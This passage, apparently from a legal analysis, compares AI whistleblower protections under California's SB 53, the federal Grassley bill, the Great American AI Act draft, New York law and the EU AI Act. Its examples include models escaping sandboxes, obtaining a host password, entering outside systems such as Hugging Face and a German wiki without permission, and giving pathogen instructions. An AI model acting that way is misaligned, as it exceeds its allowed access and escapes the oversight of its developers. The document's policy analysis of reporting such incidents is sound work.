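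Even so, LawAI calls the whistleblower provisions a partial success, mainly because employees can now report many more safety problems. The reasonable-cause standard favours employees, and directors must see what staff report internally. LawAI also argues that the people with the strongest protection are those best placed to judge the risks.

Another of its points is that staff who don't know whether the company has reported an incident may report it themselves. A company that has reported it can prevent this by telling them, which gives it a reason to share information. This could offset any tendency for companies to respond to whistleblower laws by telling fewer people about hazards. The incentive doesn't help when a company wants to hide an incident, and a company could still keep most of its staff from learning that an incident had happened.

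SB 53's duties on companies probably do more for whistleblowers than its new protection for reports of catastrophic risk. The duties give rights to every employee, who can use them without estimating how many people might die. Federal employees have had protection for reporting lawful but unsafe practices since 1978, without a 50-person threshold, although Wiener has described such protection as a bold new step.

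### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He has since announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. No fine under SB 53 and no retaliation suit by a covered employee has become public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first yearly summaries of incident and employee reports are due from January 2027. They will leave out names and combine the cases, but should show whether anyone is using the law.

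OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but has called for California to strengthen it since the break-in. In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organisations that verify AI safety, while AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. SB 813 adds a separate chapter to the Government Code instead of amending SB 53, whose whistleblower sections appear unchanged since the legislature passed them.

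Newsom went further in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September. Moses reports that Newsom asked state agencies in the order for recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards. Two weeks later, Wolffe reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) that Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could prepare to enforce new AI laws before the legislature passes them.

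Broader incident-reporting requirements would help whistleblowers even if the legislature did not amend the Labor Code. If developers had been required to report every case in which a model entered an outside system without permission, any OpenAI employee who knew about the German wiki could have reported the company's failure to disclose it as a violation, regardless of her job or how small the damage was. The change would not help the contractor, and it would help the product engineer only after an incident had happened.

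## Federal bills in Congress

SB 53 gives little protection to the product engineer and the contractor who saw the pathogen answers, and probably none to someone doing the same work in Texas. A bill before Congress could protect all of them. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a companion bill in the House. A press release from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), gives two reasons for the bill: technology companies know far more than regulators about the risks of their products, and restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from reporting those risks to the government.

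In June 2026, members of Congress included whistleblower provisions in two more measures: an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, and the Great American AI Act, a draft that would also displace some state AI laws for three years.

### Who could report under the Grassley bill

Commentators disagree about whether the original bill covers contractors. In August 2026, Raqda Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch wrote in Tech Policy Press that the defence amendment strengthens the bill by protecting contractors as well as employees. Luskin had read the original bill as already covering contractors.

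Luskin is right, because section 2(6) of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines a "covered individual" to include current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch had said the same a month earlier in a clause-by-clause critique written with Mark Gitau, also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), so the August sentence was probably a slip.

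The definition of "employer" leaves some contractors' protection in doubt. It covers anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, so a freelance tester who invoices the developer is protected from retaliation by the developer. If a staffing agency pays the tester instead, the developer could end the assignment and argue that only the agency is the tester's employer.

The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so an engineer would not need to know how large her company's training runs are to tell whether it covers her. It would also apply to a bank or hospital that uses AI. Its definition of "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

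### What they could report

The bill protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that any employee can download a new model's weights could report this before any theft occurs, without having to show that a theft would endanger anyone. The technology must be at or near the state of the art at the time, so a lapse involving an old but still dangerous model might not qualify.

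A sandbox escape is harder to fit into this definition, which concerns a person acquiring the technology. A model can reach the internet without anyone acquiring its weights.

The second subject is an "AI violation", which has two parts. Part A covers any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. An employee who believed her company was evading such an order could report it under part A.

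She could not use limb A to report a breach of SB 53, because SB 53 is a state law. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws too, and point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act already protects federal employees who report a violation of "any law". The change would matter most to contractors and to employees outside California, since section 1102.5 already protects California employees who report breaches of state law.

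Limb B extends to conduct that breaks no law, because it covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety. It uses the federal danger standard, without SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. The definition's inclusion of dangers that AI "may pose" could also help an employee who reports a grave but unlikely hazard, although courts might decide that the phrase adds nothing to the older standard.

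Strictly, the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, although summaries often say that it protects reports of the danger itself. Suppose the San Francisco engineer reads the logs on Monday morning, sees that the model has obtained the host machine's password, and emails her manager at once. Nobody has had time to respond, so the company could argue that she reported no failure and that it may fire her for the email. If the manager replies that the tests will go ahead, she has a failure to report, and a letter to an agency on Tuesday would be much safer for her than Monday's email.

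This result is perverse because the earliest internal warning gets the weakest protection. A court might avoid it by treating the unsafe test setup itself as the failure, but the engineer would have to send her email before knowing whether a court would do so.

Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They object that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. The first objection is a little overstated. The bill covers reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she could be wrong about either part and still be protected. The second objection is stronger, because an employer that had set up a working group could at least dispute whether her belief was reasonable.

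Congress would lose little by deleting the phrase. It spares a company that has stopped its tests and is repairing the sandbox from reports about a danger it is already dealing with. But the bill penalises only retaliation, and a company that is handling a hazard properly has no need to fire the person who mentioned it.

### Where they could take a report

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects internal reports to a supervisor or to anyone at the company who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. People who start or assist an official investigation, or testify in one, are protected too. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

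State agencies probably count under the Grassley bill because it omits the word "Federal," which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act places before "regulatory or law enforcement agency." Gitau and colleagues recommend naming state regulators and attorneys general in the bill, which would remove the doubt.

The Grassley bill protects only a "lawful act", which may not include handing over documents that contain trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets to report a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a failure to respond to danger an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal. An employer could therefore argue that an employee reporting such a failure may describe the documents to an agency but not give it copies. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to every report the bill protects.

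### From the Labor Department to federal court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure taken from a statute for aviation workers. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed the case in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court, where either side could request a jury trial.

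The bill lets an employee sue within six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. Gitau and colleagues list this limitation period among the bill's strengths, but it applies only to the lawsuit. The employee must first complain to the department, and the aviation statute gives workers just 90 days to do that. Unless a court decided that the bill replaces this deadline, an employee who waited four months to complain would probably lose her claim.

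Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to add injunctions so that employees can keep their jobs while a case continues. Under the procedure borrowed from the aviation statute, the department can already order a company to take a worker back once it finds reasonable cause, and the company's objections do not suspend that order. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these preliminary orders, so an express power to grant injunctions would still be useful.

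An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The department or court could order any other appropriate remedy. The bill offers no cash awards for reporting, as the National Whistleblower Center notes in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The value of "double back pay" depends on whether it includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that pay receives half of it in shares and is out of work for a year. She gets about $1.1 million if a court counts the shares as pay, but $557,000 if it counts only cash, in which case the doubling merely makes up for the excluded equity. She could also claim the shares as ordinary damages, but courts have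 often treated the value of unvested equity as speculative.

### Waivers and forced arbitration

Under section 3(c), no contract, policy or condition of employment may waive the bill's rights and remedies. The ban expressly covers agreements that require arbitration or mediation before the employee seeks relief. A fired engineer could therefore take her case to a jury even if she had signed an arbitration agreement.

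A company could not justify punishing someone for a protected report by citing a consent requirement like the one alleged in the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. It could still enforce a promise not to criticise the company in the press.

The bill also might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo. It forbids employers from retaliating through the terms of "post-employment", so a company could not cancel a former employee's vested shares for writing to a regulator. But OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he would not sign an agreement, and refusing to sign is not among the acts the bill protects.

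### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so an amendment to it can become law without the House and Senate finding time for a separate AI bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the Grassley-Coons amendment, SA 6115, among those submitted on 24 June. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe its protections as nearly identical to the original bill's and think it has the best chance of reaching a vote.

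The Great American AI Act would protect whistleblowers much less than the Grassley bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its whistleblower section covers employees and independent contractors but protects only reports of "AI violations", defined as violations of federal law related to AI. It omits the Grassley bill's coverage of security vulnerabilities and dangers. Obernolte is also the lead House sponsor of the Grassley bill.

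| | SB 53 | Grassley bill | SA 6115 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Employees and contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
| Subject matter | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Security lapses, violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Nearly the same as the Grassley bill | Violations of federal law related to AI |
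| Recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues able to act | Nearly the same | Recipients inside and outside the company |
| Remedies | Injunction and attorney's fees, with no mention of back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Nearly the same | Modelled on the House version of the Grassley bill |
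| Waivers | Contracts may not prevent reports, but forced arbitration remains possible | Void, including forced arbitration | Void, including forced arbitration | Void, including forced arbitration |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the Grassley bill the gold standard for such legislation. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection in the Great American AI Act a serious defect. State laws, including California's, already protect employees who report violations, so he thinks a federal version adds little. It would do more for contractors, whom California's section 1102.5 mostly leaves out. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to fix the Act's whistleblower section.

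### The dispute over preemption

The Grassley bill has no clause preempting, or displacing, state law on the same subject, so it would set a minimum and leave states free to protect more people. The Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the suspension would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

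Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Bullock also supports a federal framework, because the federal government has far more expertise and staff than any state and will have to respond if AI becomes a national security problem. He would rather Congress built the capacity to respond now than left officials to improvise, as they did when they used export controls against Anthropic in June.

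Whistleblower groups had rejected such a trade six months before the draft appeared. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders co-signed by the National Whistleblower Center and several other groups, supports the Grassley bill but says Congress must never exchange it for preemption. It argues that state AI laws determine what employees can report, and that without them whistleblowers would have "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". It adds that preemption would remove SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risks that involve no violation of law. Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

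The letter's argument holds if Congress preempts the state laws without replacing them. Employees could still report dangers under limb B of the Grassley bill, but the agency receiving the report might have no rule to enforce. The argument is weaker against the Great American AI Act, because the draft creates federal duties. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors twice a year, and all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. Breaking these rules would violate federal law, so employees could report it.

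Some of the federal duties would be broader than California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counts loss of control of a frontier model, or failure of its risk-mitigation measures, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below their threshold, would probably have qualified. An employee who knew the company had not reported it could then have disclosed that violation to the authorities.

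The Commerce Department could also set a minimum standard for safety frameworks. A demanding standard would give employees more breaches to report at companies that now promise little, such as xAI, whose framework Bullock describes as bare-bones. The department may not write one, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock.

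The draft would disadvantage employees at small developers because its definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that train a frontier model but have revenue of $50 million or less, counting their affiliates. SB 53 requires such companies to report incidents.

It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower sections would survive. A rule against firing people does not govern how a company trains a model, so California could argue that those sections regulate employment and are not preempted. Section 1102.5 should survive because it is a law of general application, and it covers breaches of both federal and state law. The letter's prediction that preemption would remove every protection it lists is therefore overstated.

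Bullock concludes that the draft is the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording when deciding whether it is preempted. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California could not apply its ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because the ban in effect regulated the slaughterhouses' operations, which federal law governs. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot rule that a company can obey only by retraining its model might be preempted, even though the draft exempts activities after deployment.

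Bullock worries more about laws that states have not passed yet, because he expects AI risks to grow, and states to act on them, during the three years. The wider incident reporting that California is now considering could be blocked, since incidents during testing happen while a model is still in development. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits that replaced only the state laws on those subjects.

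That exchange would serve whistleblowers well if the federal law also included the Grassley bill's protection for reporting dangers. Without it, employees would have some new violations to report but no federal protection for reporting dangers that are legal, and they might lose California's protection for doing so.

### Gaps that remain

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support all three federal measures to varying degrees but identify three gaps. One is that the bills help people only after they have spoken. The bills make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but do not stop a company from writing one. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to close this gap by copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

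The second gap concerns outside testers whom the developer does not pay. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation that tests a model under an unpaid partnership. If she reported that the developer had published only its favourable results, her employer could not punish her, but the Grassley bill would not stop the developer from cutting off her access to the model.

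Congress fixed a similar omission in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections to subsidiaries. The Labor Department had read the law so narrowly that, according to Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would protect the evaluator but not an academic who tests a public chatbot uninvited.

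The Great American AI Act would partly fill this gap in another way. Its licensed auditors could demand unredacted records from large developers. If an auditor found that a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days.

The third gap is equity. Under the existing wording, a court might treat cancelling shares as retaliation, or it might find the shares' value too speculative, particularly at a private company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch say one sentence naming loss of equity as retaliation would remove the doubt. The sentence should also cover exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI has also threatened.

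The July critique also identifies a gap that may matter more to some employees than any of these. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean having to leave the country, and back pay does not help much with that. Gitau and colleagues propose work permits and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending.

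They also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 in California. Fines on that scale would affect a developer's decision to retaliate even if the employee's own losses were small.

Their proposal on public disclosure would protect an employee who goes to the press after official channels have failed, when danger is imminent, or when she reasonably believes that reporting through them would be futile. It excludes only classified information. A prompt that makes a private company's model explain how to grow a pathogen is usually not classified, so the proposal should also exclude technical details that would help someone cause the harm.

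### Where the measures stand in December 2026

None of the three federal measures appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate referred the Grassley bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, a National Whistleblower Center article, describes both the Senate and House versions as still pending.

SA 6115 was one of 541 amendments to the defence bill that senators submitted on the same day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which leaves it available for a later vote. Its terms would become law only if they were in the final text that both chambers pass.

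The Great American AI Act had not been formally introduced when Bullock wrote in July. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

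## New York and the European Union

A general employment statute in New York already gives AI staff much of what the Grassley bill would, though it never mentions AI. The European Union also relies on a general law, its 2019 whistleblowing directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

### New York Labor Law § 740

Before 2022, section 740 would have given an AI engineer little protection. According to Davis+Gilbert's *New York Whistleblower Statute Amended to Significantly Expand Worker Protections* (2022), it protected employees only if they reported an actual violation of law that also endangered the public or amounted to health care fraud. The legislature then amended the section, and the current text, as FindLaw publishes it, protects an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific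 danger to the public health or safety".

If the San Francisco engineer had worked in Manhattan in 2024, she would have had a good claim. Section 740 would have protected both her email to her manager and her letter to an agency. She could also have refused to run the test, because the section covers refusing to take part in dangerous practices as well as illegal ones. She would still have had to show that an escape threatened public health or safety, not just the company's computers.

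The section has no threshold for computing power, revenue or casualties. It applies to every employer with at least one employee, and it protects former staff and individual contractors, unless the contractors are themselves employers. The contractor who saw the pathogen answers, whom SB 53 does not cover, would therefore be protected in New York, though a tester who employs an assistant might not be.

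An employee may report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes legislatures and their members, courts, regulators, prosecutors and police, but not newspapers.

Before she goes to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. That is sensible when managers don't know about a hazard, but it gives a firm that wants to hide one advance warning. The statute therefore lifts the requirement in five situations, three of which matter most here:

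- the danger to the public is imminent and serious
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

An engineer can rely on the last of these if her manager has told her that the tests will go ahead. Her position is harder if the manager promises to look into her concern, because the statute doesn't say how long a reasonable opportunity lasts.

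A New York employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and may ask for a jury. A court can order her employer to reinstate her or pay her for future earnings instead, and to compensate her for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which might include shares. It can also award attorney's fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. These remedies go well beyond those SB 53 mentions.

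Retaliation under section 740 includes damaging a former employee's prospects elsewhere and threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities. The section does not give a fired researcher more time on a visa, and it does not ban forced arbitration. A court may also make an employee pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact.

### The RAISE Act

New York also has a statute for frontier developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it contains no whistleblower protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

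The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) protected whistleblowers when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the New York State Senate. Staff could tell the company or the state attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the company was obeying the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protection also covered corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

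The New York State Senate's later print of the bill, S6953-B, which became the December law, already lacked this section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also dates the removal to an amendment before that of March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendment, which replaced the whole article without putting the section back. One of that amendment's new headings, "Loss of equity", is probably the counterpart of SB 53's clause that a fall in share value is not property damage, rather than a protection for employees with shares.

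Employees lost less than this history suggests, because section 740 covers most of the same people and has no 100-person threshold. But the deleted section would have helped in some cases that section 740 handles badly. It would have protected unpaid advisers, and it would not have required anyone to warn the company first. Its phrase "substantial risk" fits a small chance of a very large disaster better than section 740's "specific danger" does. Section 740 forbids only retaliation, while the deleted section also forbade companies to prevent disclosures, so it could have applied to a silencing agreement before anyone spoke.

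From January, the RAISE Act will give New York employees more violations to report. Large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks much like California's. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

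The Act goes beyond SB 53 in two ways. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed, so employees of a listed company will know that the Act covers it. The office can also write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Section 740 covers breaches of rules as well as statutes, so each new requirement would expand what employees can report under it without new legislation.

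The office may need that power for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. The December version of the Act covered some incidents that hurt nobody, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if they gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amended Act instead uses California's term "critical safety incident". Cooley describes other key definitions as copied from California, so New York's law probably has the same gap as California's.

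### How the EU directive covers AI

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Member states must meet these standards through their own laws, so an employee usually relies on her country's version. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

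Article 87 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and came into force six days earlier, did not postpone it. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) changes no articles between Article 77 and Article 95, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date stayed the same.

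The Omnibus delayed some of the duties that employees could report a company for breaching. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers, have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

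The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors and suppliers. Former staff qualify, and so do job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The directive also protects people who confidentially help a whistleblower make a report, and the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if they could face retaliation at work for it.

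The EU Whistleblower Directive covers a narrower subject matter than New York's law because a report must concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. The report can be based on reasonable suspicion, and it can concern breaches that are very likely to happen or "attempts to conceal such breaches". For the most capable models, this often comes close to protecting reports of danger. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that such models pose to the EU's public or market, so ignoring a grave hazard may itself be a breach.

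Koivula and Koch, in a guide on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, say it is unclear whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify under the directive. An engineer worried about the sandbox for an unreleased model may therefore have a weaker claim under the directive than under section 740.

### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Under the EU directive, employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Employees can report to a national authority without using the internal channel first. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If employees report to an EU body instead, the directive protects them on the same terms.

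Unlike SB 53 and section 740, the directive can protect disclosure to the public. An employee may go to the press if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed. She may do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so immediately if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

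If her employer then punishes her, she has to prove only that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation unless the employer proves it had duly justified grounds for the punishment. In New York and California, the employee first needs evidence that connects the punishment to her report.

No contract, policy or arbitration agreement can waive these rights. An employee is not liable for revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think that doing so was necessary to expose the breach. This protection is broader than the American trade-secret immunity because it can also cover public disclosure. She may also rely on documents she took, unless taking them was itself a crime. Member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report or knowingly makes a false one.

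### The AI Office's tool and the code of practice

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a developer. They can attach documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Until August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the tool, because the EU Whistleblower Directive did not yet automatically cover them.

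The office can act on the tips it receives. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $150 million, more than the $100 million that disclosure cost the firm in the earlier model. The Omnibus also lets the office inspect companies that build products such as chatbots on their own models. Its officials can enter only premises inside the EU. They can also copy records, question staff and order the company to keep documents, so a tip about which log to ask for could be very useful.

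The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists signs of a "healthy risk culture", including telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The last item is wider than the directive because it doesn't depend on a breach of law. But the code offers these only as examples, and a fired employee would struggle to sue an employer for ignoring one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

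### The same test result in three cities

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. In December 2026, a test shows that its new model can break into a simulated hospital network and shut down the life-support machines without human help. Managers leave the result out of the published safety report, which describes the model's cyber risk as low, and release the model worldwide. One software engineer in each office, none of whom works on safety, sees the test log.

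| | San Francisco | New York | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which breaches SB 53 | The danger itself, or a breach of law | A breach of the AI Act and the attempt to conceal it |
| To whom | A government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor or a public body | The internal channel, a French authority or the AI Office |
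| To the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if officials fail to act, or at once in some emergencies |
| Protection | Section 1102.5 | Section 740, including lost pay and possible punitive damages | French law under the directive, with a presumption of retaliation |

The New York engineer can probably skip the warning to her supervisor, because the managers who dropped the result already know about it. She should base her December report on the danger rather than on a violation of the RAISE Act, since the Act's duties don't begin until January. The Paris engineer has a reasonable argument for going straight to a newspaper, because the model is already available to attackers. But the company would answer that a simulation is not an emergency, so she would be safer reporting to the AI Office first.

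If the company had neither released the model nor said anything about it, the engineer in San Francisco would have no protection, and neither would the product engineer who found the pathogen answers. Section 740 would still protect the engineer in New York. The directive might not protect the engineer in Paris, but France's own whistleblower law also covers threats to the general interest, so she would probably be protected too.

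### National differences and staff outside the EU

An engineer in Paris is covered by a national law that goes beyond the EU minimum, but many of her colleagues elsewhere in Europe are not. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) found in April that all 27 member states had passed whistleblower laws, but none fully complied with the directive. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*, some countries protect only people who report inside the organisation first, although the directive lets whistleblowers choose whether to do so. The network also found gaps in the rules on burden of proof, interim relief and compensation.

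The law firm Heuking (2026) describes a ruling by the labour court in Hamm that Germany's whistleblower law did not protect allegations an employee made in a meeting with the employer, because the employee had not used a reporting channel. An engineer in Germany who emailed her manager could face the same objection, while the same email would count as a report in New York. The court also held that the burden of proof does not shift merely because a punishment follows a report. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, under which the employee must prove only the report and the detriment.

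When Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025, member states had not yet built AI Act reports into their national systems, and Ireland had not designated anyone to receive disclosures about AI. Koivula and Koch expected employees to be better protected if they reported to national authorities than if they reported directly to Brussels. The directive treats both kinds of report equally, but a fired employee will have to enforce that rule in a national court.

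A larger limit for frontier AI is that most people who train American companies' models work in the United States. Koivula and Koch say that whistleblowers are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship. Someone abroad on an EU contract is therefore protected, whatever her nationality, but the San Francisco engineer, on a Californian contract, is not. She could still send the hospital test to the AI Office, since its tool is open to people with a professional connection to the developer and the company sells the model in Europe. If the company identified her, she would have to persuade a Californian court that a "government agency" under section 1102.5 can be a foreign one.

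## How a retaliation claim is proved

Suppose the San Francisco engineer has made a report that California law covers, and the company then fires her. To win a retaliation claim, she must show that she made a protected disclosure, that the company knew or suspected that she had made it, that the company took action against her, and that the disclosure contributed to that action. The company can still win by proving that it would have fired her anyway.

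### Disclosure, knowledge and punishment

In California, telling a manager about a problem can count as a disclosure even if he already knows about it. The state's supreme court rejected employers' arguments to the contrary in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), holding that a bartender made a disclosure when she complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her, which he already knew. An engineer's email to a manager who has already read the same logs would also count.

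Section 1102.5 covers an employer that only suspects an employee of reporting, but the employee has to prove the suspicion. Anonymity therefore makes it harder for an employer to punish a report, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove. If the engineer uses SB 53's anonymous channel and loses her job a month later, she will need evidence that her employer suspected her, such as a record of her manager looking up who had opened the log.

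In a large company, the executive who approves a dismissal may know nothing about the employee's report. Courts can still hold the company responsible if the executive relied on a manager who did know and wanted the employee dismissed. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about a military reservist.

Firing someone is an adverse action. For lesser measures, California courts ask whether the employer materially affected the terms or conditions of the job, and under *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal USA* (2005) they can consider a series of small acts together. Cutting off a researcher's access to the computers she needs for her experiments would probably qualify, but leaving her out of one meeting probably would not.

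### The contributing-factor test

Causation is usually the hardest part to prove, and it is where whistleblower laws differ most from ordinary employment law. In the leading California case, Wallen Lawson looked after the paint manufacturer PPG's products in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics line and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG ordered an end to the practice but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson. It fired Lawson in 2017, citing poor performance.

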